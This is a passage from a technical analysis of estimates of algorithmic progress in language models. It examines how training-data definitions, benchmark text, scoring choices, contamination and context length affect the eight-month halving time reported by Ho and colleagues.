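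| Definition of training data | March 2024 median | NeurIPS 2024 median |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size (main fit) | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Tokens seen, unknowns dropped | 3.5 months | 3.0 months |
| Tokens seen, unknowns set to one epoch | 9.1 months | 1.7 months |
| Discounted repeats, unknowns dropped | 5.7 months | 3.4 months |
| Discounted repeats, unknowns set to one epoch | 9.2 months | 5.8 months |

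The median estimates in the March version run from 3.5 to 9.2 months, which correspond to efficiency gains of about 11 and 2.5 times a year. The intervals are wide, and Ho and colleagues concluded there that the main result was robust because the ranges overlap. In the NeurIPS version, they call the estimates highly noisy. When they measured tokens seen and assumed one epoch where the number was unknown, the interval ran from −7.3 to 20.2 months, and they found no statistically significant improvement in compute efficiency.

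The definition of D changes the compute attributed to each model. Training compute depends on the number of tokens a model processes, including repeats, so 6ND equals training compute only if D is the number of tokens seen. If D is dataset size, a model that passed over a small text 100 times seems to have used a hundredth of its real compute. Some papers in the dataset report 100 to 1,000 epochs. If older models repeated their data more often, using dataset size makes them look more efficient than they were and hides some progress. The shorter medians for tokens seen fit this explanation, but dropping the models with unknown epochs also changed the sample.

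Tokens seen is also a flawed measure of data, because a model learns much less from reading the same text for the hundredth time than from new text. Ho and colleagues kept dataset size for simplicity, though they think a definition that gives repeated text less weight is also feasible.

### Better methods and bigger models

The fit must separate the effect of newer methods from that of larger models, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is hard because the two arrived together. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a further problem that arises among models from the same year. The data do not fully capture a method's quality, and developers may consider that quality when choosing how much compute to use.

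If the developers with the best unpublished methods also train the largest models, their low losses come partly from those methods, but the formula attributes differences in loss within a year to model size and data. The scaling exponents come out too high. The doubling time equals the exponent divided by the yearly term, times ln 2, so progress looks slower than it is. If the best methods belong to groups with little compute, the exponents come out too low and progress looks faster than it is. For example, halving the March data exponent from 0.040 to 0.020 would cut the doubling time of effective data from 9.2 to 4.6 months.

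The direction of this bias is uncertain because the dataset does not record the hidden quality. Large companies have probably had more compute and more unpublished know-how, which would make the eight-month estimate too slow. But many academic papers in the dataset introduce clever designs at a small scale, which would bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

### Compute against algorithms

Ho and colleagues used the fitted formula to divide improvements in perplexity between larger scale and better algorithms. They calculated Shapley values, which average how much each factor adds when combined with the others. They attribute 60–95% of the improvement to scaling compute and 5–40% to algorithms. Larger datasets count as scaling, since training on more tokens takes more compute.

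The share depends on the pair of models they compare. The figures below come from adding their separate percentages for the efficiency of data and parameters:

| Older and newer model | Algorithms' share, March 2024 | Algorithms' share, NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 41% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 19% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 21% | 18% |
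| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 5% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 13% | 13% |

Algorithms' share of the performance gains was largest in the comparison that ends in 2016 and smallest between 2018 and 2019, when developers began to scale up compute sharply. In an article by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, where some of the researchers work, Besiroglu said that the falling share doesn't necessarily imply a slowdown in algorithmic innovation. Ho and colleagues prefer the explanation that investment in compute grew faster than algorithms improved.

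They tested whether the pace changed by allowing the rate of progress to differ before and after a chosen year. With a break at the start of 2017, progress was much faster in the later period. With breaks in other years from 2016 to 2020, it was usually only slightly faster. They see no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but note that their data are too limited to rule out a smaller one.

The best-known number from the paper, a gain of about 22,000 times from algorithms between 2014 and 2023, is extrapolated from the halving time. Nine years contain 14.4 periods of 7.5 months, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Ho and colleagues multiplied this by a roughly million-fold increase in physical compute to get a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth, though they put its share at slightly under two-thirds.

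Compounding over nine years magnifies any uncertainty in the doubling time. The March median of 8.4 months would give a gain of about 7,400 times, and the NeurIPS median of 6.1 months would give about 210,000. At 22 months, the long end of the headline interval, the gain is only 30 times. At two months it is about 2 × 10^16, which is implausible.

Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They observe no gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, in their dataset, but they would not expect to, because early researchers are unlikely to have trained models with enormous amounts of compute. They also warn that the value of an innovation depends on scale. Some early improvements may stop helping as models grow, and some recent ones may give little or no benefit to small models. Older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the transformer at small scales.

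For that reason, they do not claim that an extremely small model trained today with every modern innovation could match a much larger old one. Gundlach and colleagues later tested key innovations separately and surveyed the literature on others, and could account for a combined gain of less than 100 times at small compute scales.

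## How the choice of test text changes perplexity

The eight-month halving time comes from perplexity on Wikipedia articles and newspaper stories. A perplexity score depends on the test text and how it is scored, and both varied among the models used for the estimate.

### What the three benchmarks contain

Ho and colleagues chose WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank because researchers had tested language models on them for many years. Penn Treebank's articles come from the *Wall Street Journal* of 1989. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) note in *Paloma*, which presents a much broader perplexity benchmark, that Penn Treebank's text is already split into words and that a single "unknown" marker replaces uncommon words. A model trained on Penn Treebank learns to expect that marker, but one trained on ordinary web pages doesn't, so its perplexity is higher for a reason unrelated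 to how well it predicts English.

A model's vocabulary is the list of tokens it chooses from. It typically has about 10,000 entries for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. Models with larger vocabularies tend to have higher perplexities, so a perplexity of 60 on WikiText-2 isn't equivalent to 60 on WikiText-103, even though the two benchmarks use the same test articles.

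All of this text is edited English prose, so a rate found on it may not hold for code, conversation or other languages. Code may not even have a usable baseline. A recurrent network trained only on Wikipedia has seen almost no code, so training it on more Wikipedia text would probably never bring it to a modern model's perplexity on code. The measured compute saving would then be infinite, but it would reflect the old training text more than the old method.

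### One rate or a rate for each benchmark

A single pooled rate can hide large differences between test texts. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved every 6 months on Wikipedia and every 12 months on newspaper text. Those rates are two halvings a year and one halving a year. Their equally weighted average is 1.5 halvings a year, or a halving time of 8 months, which would match neither text.

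Ho and colleagues compared their preferred formula, model 7, with model 10, the variant that has separate yearly terms for each benchmark. They did so at six strengths of the penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero. The figures are mean squared prediction errors:

| Penalty strength | One rate (model 7) | Separate rates (model 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0480 | 0.0441 |
| 0.001 | 0.0481 | 0.0429 |
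| 0.0025 | 0.0484 | 0.0422 |
| 0.005 | 0.0468 | 0.0464 |
| 0.01 | 0.0468 | 0.0476 |
| 0.02 | 0.0470 | 0.0480 |

Separate rates of progress for each benchmark predict better than one common rate when the penalty is weak, and slightly worse when it is strong. At a penalty of 0.0025, a scaling law with no progress over time has an error of 0.0640. Adding one common rate lowers the error by 0.0157, and letting the rate differ by benchmark lowers it by another 0.0062, about 40% of the first reduction.

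That is weak evidence that the rates differ. A variant with one common rate and different scaling exponents for transformers reached 0.0438, so several kinds of extra flexibility help about equally. The two WikiText benchmarks share a test set, so any difference between their rates would have to come from the models and training sets. Ho and colleagues give no figures for the separate rates.

### Scoring choices against a year of progress

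Ho and colleagues estimate that one year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Several choices unrelated to the quality of a model's predictions change perplexity by as much or more. The table gives examples that they collected from earlier work. The last column is calculated from the 10% figure.

| Change | Effect on perplexity | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-word tokens instead of whole words, in one recurrent network | about 30% lower | 3.4 |
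| Undoing word-level preprocessing of WikiText-103 | about 10% lower | 1.0 |
| Moving the scoring window in larger steps | about 10% higher | −0.9 |
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to training | 8.27 to 5.59 (32% lower) | 3.7 |

Part of the drop in perplexity from sub-word tokens can come from averaging over more tokens rather than from better predictions. If a model treats "walking" as one token and gives it a probability of 0.01, its perplexity on that word is 100. If another model splits the word into "walk" and "ing" and gives them probabilities of 0.0125 and 0.8, the whole word still has a probability of 0.01, but the perplexity is 10 because it is averaged over two tokens. In practice the drop is much smaller because most common words stay whole, and some of it may be a real improvement, since sub-words help a model with rare words.

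Magnusson and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using one vocabulary wherever they can. Where they can't, they report bits per byte, the total loss converted to bits and divided by the number of bytes in the text. Both versions of "walking" then score about 0.95 bits per byte. A small bias remains because a model can spread probability over several ways of splitting the same text and the metric counts only one, but this usually changes the result by less than 0.5%.

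The preprocessing effect comes from artifacts that earlier tokenization left in WikiText-103, such as extra spaces around punctuation. Ordinary text doesn't contain these artifacts, so removing them lowers the perplexity of a model trained on ordinary text.

The stride is the number of tokens the scoring window moves at each step. With a window of 1,000 tokens and a stride of 1,000, the first tokens in each window have almost no context, so the model predicts them badly. With a stride of 500, the tester scores only the second half of each window, so every scored token has at least 500 tokens of context, but the test takes about twice the compute. Testers moved to larger strides as models grew, which makes newer models look worse and progress look slower.

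Some models also adapt to the test text as they read it, which can lower perplexity about as much as undoing the preprocessing. Ho and colleagues tried to collect scores from roughly comparable tests, but papers often left out the details needed to check this.

### When a one-time change distorts the trend

They reply that most of these inconsistencies act as noise, and that the switch to sub-word tokens probably shows up as a one-time change. They also think a 10% fall every year is far too large to come from changes in how people run the tests.

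Random differences in procedure do mostly widen the interval without moving the estimate. A one-time change is different. Suppose researchers publish equally many models each year from 2012 to 2023, and halfway through they all switch to a procedure that lowers perplexity by 30%, or loss by 0.357. A straight line through the scores then falls by

1.5 × 0.357 / 11 ≈ 0.049 a year

even if no method has improved. The measured fall in loss is about 0.105 a year, so the switch could account for nearly half of it. Without the switch, an eight-month halving time would become about 15 months.

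The size of the distortion depends on how many models switch and when. If only a fifth of the later models switch, the halving time would be just under nine months without the switch, instead of eight. A change near either end of the period tilts the trend line much less than one in the middle. The same change has a larger effect on a trend measured over four years than on one measured over eleven. Several one-time changes in the same direction are hard to tell from steady progress.

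The real fit also accounts for model size and data. If the models with the new procedure are also the largest, the fit has the bias Whitfill describes and underestimates the rate of progress. A difference in procedure between benchmarks isn't a problem, because each benchmark has its own constants A and B, but the constants can't correct for a change within one benchmark.

In one of two relevant refits, Ho and colleagues added a term proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. This gave a halving time of 5.5 months (90% interval 2.6 to 11.8), compared with 6.1 months for the preferred formula. In the March 2024 version, the same change moved the estimate from 8.4 to 8.0 months. If sub-word tokens had inflated the trend, the added term should have made progress look slower, but it made progress look slightly faster in both versions.

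This is reassuring but isn't a strong test. Most models within each benchmark have vocabularies of similar size, so the term varies little. That similarity supports the reply better than the test does, since it suggests that only a minority of models made the switch.

For the second refit they sorted the models by whether their training data included the benchmark's training set and its test set. About 85% had trained on the training set only, about 2% on neither, and about 13% on both. Keeping only the 85% gives 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6. A refit on 85% of the models was unlikely to give a very different answer, but it does show that the result does not depend on the 13%.

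The sorting is hard to reconcile with the same appendix's statement that most models in the dataset had trained on larger text collections before the test. Both can be true only if most developers also trained on the benchmark's own training set, or kept the test articles out of a collection that contained the rest.

Neither refit accounts for preprocessing, stride or adaptation during the test. The reply is probably right that these factors don't create the trend, but they could still shift the halving time by a month or more in either direction. That shift is small compared with the published interval of 2 to 22 months, but not compared with the difference between 6.1 and 8.4 months.

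### Better methods or better-matched training text

Perplexity also depends on the mix of training text, as the last row of the table shows. It fell from 8.27 to 5.59 in a 2020 experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of the GPT-3 design, in which only the mix changed and the model size and amount of training text stayed the same. If the same gain appeared between models from successive years, the fitted formula would count it as algorithmic progress.

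The loss falls by 18.5%. By the conversion in the previous section, this is equivalent to using about 60 times the compute if the scaling exponent is 0.05, and about 3,600 times if it is 0.025. Neither figure is a believable measure of how much algorithms improved.

Choosing good training text is arguably a method too. Ho and colleagues mention training on textbook-quality examples and discarding poor data as ways to train on much smaller datasets. Counting such gains as progress is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much less compute it now takes to reach a given perplexity, whatever the cause.

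Counting a perplexity gain as algorithmic progress is less reasonable if the gain comes from training text that resembles the test. Cleaner training text should lower perplexity on many kinds of writing, while more Wikipedia articles lower it mainly on Wikipedia. The 2020 experiment added both kinds of text at once, so we can't tell from its WikiText score how much each contributed.

GPT-2 shows how this could affect a measured rate. Its training text left out Wikipedia, and Ho and colleagues list it among the models whose WikiText scores are worse than they would otherwise have been. Partly for that reason, later models that trained on Wikipedia could match GPT-2 with less compute. This may partly explain why the direct comparison in the March version gave a much shorter halving time for matching GPT-2 than for matching Megatron-LM.

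### What 546 kinds of text show

Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma to replace a single test text with many. They divide its 16 sources into 546 domains using labels such as subreddit, website or programming language.

| Type of source | Sources | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets and web collections, including WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank | 7 | 18 |
| Academic papers, Wikipedia topics, websites, subreddits and programming languages | 5 | 515 |
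| Tweets in African-American and White-aligned English | 1 | 2 |
| Fringe forums with more hate speech than mainstream sites | 3 | 11 |

Paloma, a benchmark that measures perplexity on 546 domains, includes WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank as two of them. It covers only English and code, so it can't be used to check whether a rate of algorithmic progress holds in other languages.

To isolate the effect of training text, the team trained six one-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens, using the same design, vocabulary and training settings. Three were trained only on filtered versions of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The other three were trained on mixtures that also included sources such as books, academic papers and code.

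The web-only models had higher perplexity overall, and on some domains it was extremely high. The model trained on C4, one of the filtered web collections, had a perplexity of 391,171 on one set of papers from arXiv, a site for scientific preprints, but only 14 on a very similar set of academic papers from another source. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so the model did much worse than uniform guessing on the first set. The difference probably comes mostly from LaTeX, the code that authors use to typeset papers, rather than from the scientific content. The first set contains a lot of LaTeX, and web filters tend to remove such text.

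Another web-only model had a perplexity of 21,652 on programs written in Max, a language for making music. On domains like these, perplexity sometimes rose as training continued. When that happens, the method used to calculate halving times fails, because it depends on perplexity falling steadily with compute.

The models trained on mixed text behaved much more regularly, and the gaps between them stayed stable through most of training. Across Paloma, larger models and longer training improved perplexity on nearly all domains, but by different amounts.

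The test text can even reverse which model looks better. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the six models by perplexity on each source and compared each ranking with scores on eight question-answering and reasoning tasks, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the opposite order. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for an everyday description, the correlation was 0.83 for the WikiText-103 ranking and −0.77 for the C4 ranking. These values imply a correlation of about −0.3 or lower between the two perplexity rankings, so the six models, identical in size and compute, tended to fall in opposite orders on Wikipedia and on general web text.

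A researcher who counted a new training mix as an algorithmic improvement could therefore measure a gain on one of these texts and a loss on the other.

The same comparison gives little support for treating WikiText perplexity as a measure of general ability. Its correlation was 0.83 with HellaSwag but −0.67 with the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, so models that ranked better on WikiText did not tend to do better on both. However, the comparison covered only six models, and the task rankings were unstable, with an average correlation of only 0.51 between neighbouring points in training.

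Even within one text, perplexity depends heavily on a small part of the vocabulary. When a seven-billion-parameter model was tested on text from 100 websites, 5% of the vocabulary accounted for about half of the total loss. The model predicts these common tokens well on average, but they contribute a large share of the loss because they occur so often. A method that mainly improves predictions of rare names or technical terms may barely change perplexity.

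### Test text in the training data

Web collections often contain copies of test documents, which makes measured perplexity too low. Magnusson and colleagues searched their six training collections for paragraphs that exactly matched Paloma test text, ignoring very short ones, and removed every document that contained a match. They didn't do this for code, where short lines repeat too often for a match to be strong evidence of copying.

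Removing documents that contained exact matches to the test text eliminated 0.002% of documents from the cleanest training collection and 2.753% from the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, papers and code. The rates differ more than a thousandfold, so models trained on different collections can have had very different exposure to the same test. A low rate doesn't prove that a collection contains no test text, since exact matching misses passages with small changes.

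This means that changing the test text takes a lot of computation. After choosing new test documents, a researcher must search the training data again and retrain every model whose data contained them. For a trend that starts in 2012, that would include the old models. WikiText and Penn Treebank have the advantage that the old scores already exist, and many of the older models trained only on the benchmark's own training set, which is separate from the test set.

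## How context length affects the perplexity estimate

A model's perplexity also depends on how much preceding text it sees. Between 2012 and 2023, the years that Ho and colleagues studied, developers trained and tested language models on increasingly long passages. Some of the fall in perplexity that Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithmic progress may therefore come from longer contexts. Their fit did not control for context length, but a rough separate calculation suggested that its effect could be 10–60% as large as that of algorithmic progress.

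### Why earlier text helps, and why the gain shrinks

Suppose a model must predict the word after "She handed the letter to", and the correct word is "Marta". From that sentence alone, it might give "Marta" a probability of 0.02, a loss of 3.9 nats. If the model also sees the previous page, where Marta asked for the letter, it might give her name a probability of 0.4, a loss of 0.9 nats. Earlier text also reveals the topic, the writer's style and the meaning of abbreviations.

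An ideal predictor never does worse with more text, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) expresses this with the conditional entropy H_n, the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach from n preceding tokens. H_n cannot rise as n grows. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) then assumes that it falls as a power law towards a floor, which can be written as

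H_n ≈ H_∞ + b / n^κ

H_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited preceding text, and b and κ are positive constants. H_∞ is above zero because no amount of earlier text fully determines what a person will write next.

The gain per added token shrinks because the nearest text already establishes the grammar, the topic and most of the likely words. A sentence from 20 pages back is less likely to matter for the next word, and when it does matter, a nearer passage has often repeated the information. Real models can also fail to use distant text and, unlike an ideal predictor, some do worse when given more of it.

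### Loss against context length

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens and recorded the loss at each position. For a model of fixed size, loss fell roughly as a power law in the position. Larger models had larger exponents, so they gained more from the preceding text.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that models learn short-range patterns earlier in training than long-range ones. Even fairly small models trained on eight-token passages beat the largest 1,024-token models on the first few tokens, because they could devote all their capacity to those tokens. A score on very short passages can therefore favour a model that can't use long passages.

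The relation depends on the kind of data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes a power law plus a constant for language and for video frames, but not for images, where the loss is highest for the first pixels and near the centre. The relation should also vary between collections of text, because a longer window adds nothing useful once it covers the whole document. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses the web collection C4 to test short-context prediction because many of its documents are short.

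Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, measured the effect at longer lengths. They continued training Meta's Llama 2 models on sequences of 16,384 or 32,768 tokens and fitted the validation loss as a function of the context length c:

L(c) = (α / c)^β + γ

The values of α, β and γ differ for each model size. The constant γ is the loss the model would approach as its context grew, and the first term is the extra loss from a limited context. For the 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the context multiplies the extra loss by 2^(−β), or about 0.7, so β is about 0.51.

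This does not mean that the total loss falls by 30%. Since only the part above γ shrinks, L(2c) = 0.7 × L(c) + 0.3 × γ. The table shows an example with an invented γ of 1.50 and an invented loss of 1.70 at 4,096 tokens:

| Context length | Loss | Perplexity | Loss saved per 1,000 added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.700 | 5.47 | |
| 8,192 | 1.640 | 5.16 | 0.0146 |
| 16,384 | 1.598 | 4.94 | 0.0051 |
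| 32,768 | 1.569 | 4.80 | 0.0018 |

Each doubling of context length removes 30% of what remains above the floor and adds twice as many tokens as the previous doubling, so the gain per added token falls by almost two-thirds each time.

The first doubling in this example lowers the loss by 3.5%, about as much as a year of algorithmic progress does at a loss of 3.0. But the gain depends heavily on the floor. With a γ of 1.65 instead of 1.50, the same doubling would lower the loss by only 0.9%.

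### The 10–60% calculation

Ho and colleagues combined the relation from Xiong and colleagues with a record of typical context lengths that Harm de Vries published in 2023 to estimate roughly how much the loss fell each year because contexts got longer, for example by a few percent. This was typically between 10% and 60% of the yearly fall in loss that their fitted formula attributes to algorithmic progress. The power law from Kaplan and colleagues gave similar results.

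At a loss of 3.0, a year of algorithmic progress lowers the loss by about 3.5%. If longer contexts account for 10–60% of that progress, they lowered the loss by 0.35–2.1% a year, or perplexity by 1–6%. If context length doubled every year and each doubling removed 30% of the loss above the assumed floor, that excess would have to be between 1.2% and 7% of the total loss. Modest changes in the floor or in the growth of contexts are therefore enough to span the whole 10–60% range, and Ho and colleagues say that the answer depends on how quickly contexts expanded.

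The Llama 2 curves may not describe the models in the dataset well. They come from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and most models in the dataset were probably much smaller. Both Kaplan and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues found that larger models gain more from context, so the calculation may overstate the effect. But early models had short contexts, where each added token helps most, so it could instead understate the effect. The calculation also requires the context length that testers used, not the maximum that each model accepts.

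### The halving time without longer contexts

If the whole gain from longer contexts is inside the measured trend, removing it leaves between 90% and 40% of the yearly fall in loss. The halving time is inversely proportional to that fall when the scaling exponents stay the same. Dividing the published medians by 0.9 and by 0.4 gives:

| Preferred formula | Published | Without a 10% share | Without a 60% share |
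|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 8.4 months | 9.3 months | 21 months |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 6.1 months | 6.8 months | 15 months |

The yearly saving falls from 2.7 times to between 1.5 and 2.4 times in the March version, and from 3.9 times to between 1.7 and 3.4 times in the NeurIPS version. The smallest reductions hardly matter. The largest would put both halving times above the intervals for the preferred formula, which end at 14.3 months in the March version (a 95% interval) and 11.3 months in the NeurIPS version (a 90% interval). The largest reduction would also shrink the March version's nine-year saving from about 7,400 times to about 35 times.

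These figures probably overstate the correction, because some of the gain from context may already be excluded from the trend. Larger models tended to have longer contexts, so part of that gain may appear in the fitted formula as an effect of model size and data. That would make the scaling exponents too high, the same bias Whitfill describes for unpublished methods.

### Should longer contexts count as progress?

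One view is that context length is a confounder, like the stride of the scoring window. Giving the same model more text lowers its perplexity without changing its method, so on this view a fair comparison should use equal contexts. Ho and colleagues lean towards counting longer contexts as part of algorithmic progress. They suggest that growing context length may have been an important way algorithms improved, and that the ability to handle long inputs may itself come largely from better algorithms.

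The choice between these readings turns on whether an older method could have used the longer context, and at what cost. Suppose a researcher scored an old and a new model, trained with equal compute, at two context lengths and got these invented losses:

| | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| New model | 2.90 | 2.80 |

If the old model's published score used 1,000 tokens of context and the new model's used 4,000, the measured gap is 0.20. The gap is 0.10 when both use 1,000 tokens and 0.17 when both use 4,000, because the new model makes better use of the extra text. The longer context therefore improves the new model's score by 0.10. The old model would also have gained 0.03 of this, so that part is an effect of test conditions. The other 0.07 exists only because of the newer method, and it seems reasonable to count it as algorithmic progress.

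There is evidence that older methods could not use long contexts well. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on the same data and context length as their transformers. The LSTMs did as well as transformers of the same size on tokens early in the context but worse on later ones. Llama 2 had a similar limit. When Xiong and colleagues asked an early version of their model to repeat the first sentence of its input, it could not use text more than about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back, even after extensive training on long sequences. They attributed this to its position encoding, the part of a transformer that represents how far apart two tokens are, and changed it so that distant tokens counted for more.

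Besides changing the position encoding, Xiong and colleagues trained each model on another 400 billion tokens. For the model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 1.7 × 10^23 operations by the usual formula. These models also did better on short tasks, which they attribute to the additional compute and to what the models learned from the new long texts. A comparison with the original Llama 2 therefore combines the effects of a longer context, a new method, more compute and different data.

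Counting longer contexts as progress also requires counting the compute they use. The standard formula for training compute leaves part of it out.

### The attention cost that 6ND leaves out

A transformer predicts each token by comparing it with the tokens before it, a step called attention. The longer the context, the more comparisons each token needs. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the operations for one forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, as

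operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

Width is the number of values that the model uses to represent each token. A standard transformer has N ≈ 12 × layers × width² parameters, and the backward pass, in which training works out how to adjust those parameters, costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Together these give

training operations per token ≈ 6N × (1 + context length / (12 × width))

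Kaplan and colleagues dropped the second term because their models were wide and their contexts short, which leaves 6N per token and 6ND for a whole training run. They warn that their results may not hold when the context length reaches about 12 times the width. Xiong and colleagues say attention becomes a bottleneck when the context length reaches six times the width, or 49,152 tokens for Llama 2 70B. The two thresholds probably differ by a factor of two because Xiong and colleagues count both the attention comparisons and the step that combines the results of those comparisons.

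The table gives the attention cost as a percentage of 6N under each rule:

| Width | Context length | Extra operations, 12 × width rule | Extra operations, 6 × width rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (a GPT-2 model) | 1,024 | 5% | 11% |
| 8,192 (Llama 2 70B) | 4,096 | 4% | 8% |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 17% | 33% |
| 8,192 | 131,072 | 133% | 267% |

For models with contexts of about a thousand tokens, the omission is much smaller than the other uncertainties in the eight-month estimate, but it matters for long contexts. Suppose a new model with a width of 8,192 trains on sequences of 131,072 tokens and matches an older short-context model, using a third as much compute by the 6ND formula. Under the first rule, the new model uses 2.3 times that amount, so the saving is about 1.3-fold instead of threefold.

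*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) still uses the simpler formula, 6ND, to estimate compute, and treats the context limit as a separate variable. Its example of this notation includes limits of up to 128k tokens. The formula can be a good approximation if most training sequences are much shorter than the limit, because the compute used for attention depends on the lengths the model processes.

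### Savings in time and memory

FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes long contexts more practical without reducing the number of operations. A simple implementation of attention stores a matrix with one entry for every pair of tokens, which is about 17 million entries at 4,096 tokens and about 268 million at 16,384. FlashAttention computes the same result without storing the whole matrix in the GPU's main memory, which avoids much of the slow reading and writing there.

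Xiong and colleagues used FlashAttention and saw a negligible increase in memory use as sequences grew. When they increased the sequence length from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, training speed for the 70-billion-parameter model fell by about 17%, so each token took about 20% longer. The formulas above predict 12% more operations per token under the first rule and 23% under the second, so the slowdown roughly matches the predicted increase in operations.

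A researcher who measures perplexity against 6ND would see no gain from FlashAttention itself, because it changes neither number at a fixed context length. But if a developer uses the saved time and memory to train on longer sequences, perplexity falls at the same 6ND, which looks like algorithmic progress. If the developer instead uses the savings to train on more tokens, perplexity falls at a higher 6ND, which looks like more compute.

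Conversely, a method can need fewer operations but take longer. *Linear Transformers Are Faster After All* (Buckman and Gelada, 2024) discusses a variant of attention in which the number of operations grows in proportion to context length instead of its square. Early experiments found that large language models with this design trained more slowly than ordinary transformers, and many people dismissed the approach. How much a method saves can depend on whether the savings are measured in operations, time or memory.

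### How much the transformer gained

Context length also affects the estimated value of the transformer, the largest single innovation that Ho and colleagues tried to measure. They multiplied the loss in their formula by a constant between 0 and 1 for transformers and left it unchanged for all other designs, mostly recurrent networks. They then calculated how much more compute the other designs would need to reach the transformer's loss. The table gives the medians, with 95% intervals for the March version and 90% intervals for the NeurIPS one:

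| | March 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss | 4.6% (3.0 to 7.0) | 5.4% (3.8 to 6.9) |
| Compute-equivalent gain at 10^25 operations | 7.2 times (3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 times (4.3 to 34.5) |
| Compute-equivalent gain at 10^22 operations | 6.6 times (3.2 to 28.2) | 8.4 times (4.2 to 19.5) |

Because the scaling exponent is small, reducing loss by about 5% is equivalent to a large increase in compute. With the exponent of about 0.025 that the March coefficients imply, a 4.6% reduction is equivalent to using about 6.6 times the compute and a 5.4% reduction to using about 9.2 times, close to the published figures. Ho and colleagues equate the gain with roughly a fifth of the algorithmic progress over nine years, or nearly two years of progress.

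The paper gives two reasons why the transformer might be worth more than estimated. It may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute effectively, in which case some of the gain credited to compute belongs to the transformer. Tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context might also show a larger advantage, because recurrent networks fall behind on later tokens.

In an invented example, an LSTM and a transformer have the same loss on the first 200 tokens of a passage, and the transformer's loss is 8% lower on every token after that. If the LSTM's loss is the same at every position, changing only the passage length from 256 tokens to 1,024 raises the transformer's average advantage from 1.75% to 6.4%. With an exponent of 0.025 relating loss to compute, the first advantage is equivalent to using twice the compute and the second to using 14 times as much.

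The dataset isn't enough to determine how much of the overall trend came from the transformer. Ho and colleagues refitted their formula to only the non-transformer designs, which removed almost half the data. In the March version, this gave a median halving time of 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means efficiency was getting worse, so the refit is compatible with rapid progress, slow progress or decline among those designs.

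### How the average hides distant text

Longer contexts may explain a sizeable part of the yearly fall in perplexity, even though perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model can use distant text. Both can be true because the yearly fall is small and perplexity weights every token equally.

A passage of 10,000 tokens might contain 100 tokens, such as names and figures from the opening pages, that are predictable only from distant text. Suppose one model gives each of these a probability of 0.9, another gives each 0.01, and the two agree on everything else. The second model's loss is 4.5 higher on each of the 100 tokens but only 0.045 higher averaged over the passage, which raises its perplexity by 4.6%. At the 10% a year that Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that fails at nearly every long-range prediction would look about five months out of date. If only ten tokens depended on distant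 text, it would look about two weeks out of date.

Xiong and colleagues provide a real case. They compared the original Llama 2 position encoding, which kept the model from using text beyond about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, with their adjusted version on sequences of 32,768 tokens:

| Text | Perplexity, original encoding | Perplexity, adjusted encoding | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.548 | 6.323 | 3.4% |
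| Common Crawl | 6.816 | 6.780 | 0.5% |
| Wikipedia | 3.802 | 3.771 | 0.8% |

Most of the eight-month estimate is based on Wikipedia text, where the improvement equals about one month of average progress. The gain is four times as large on books, probably because they are long enough for distant passages to matter more often.

*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compares three long-context models with Llama 2, which accepts only 4,096 tokens. Llama 2's perplexity was comparable to theirs, and the models' perplexities did not match their performance on most of the question-answering and summarisation tasks. The paper suggests that perplexity may mainly reflect how well a model uses nearby text.

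Perplexity can also fail to reflect the effects of training data. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024) reports that two mixtures of training text can produce models with similar validation loss but substantially different ability to retrieve information from a long input. A researcher who compared these models by perplexity would see almost no difference between the two mixtures.

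### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

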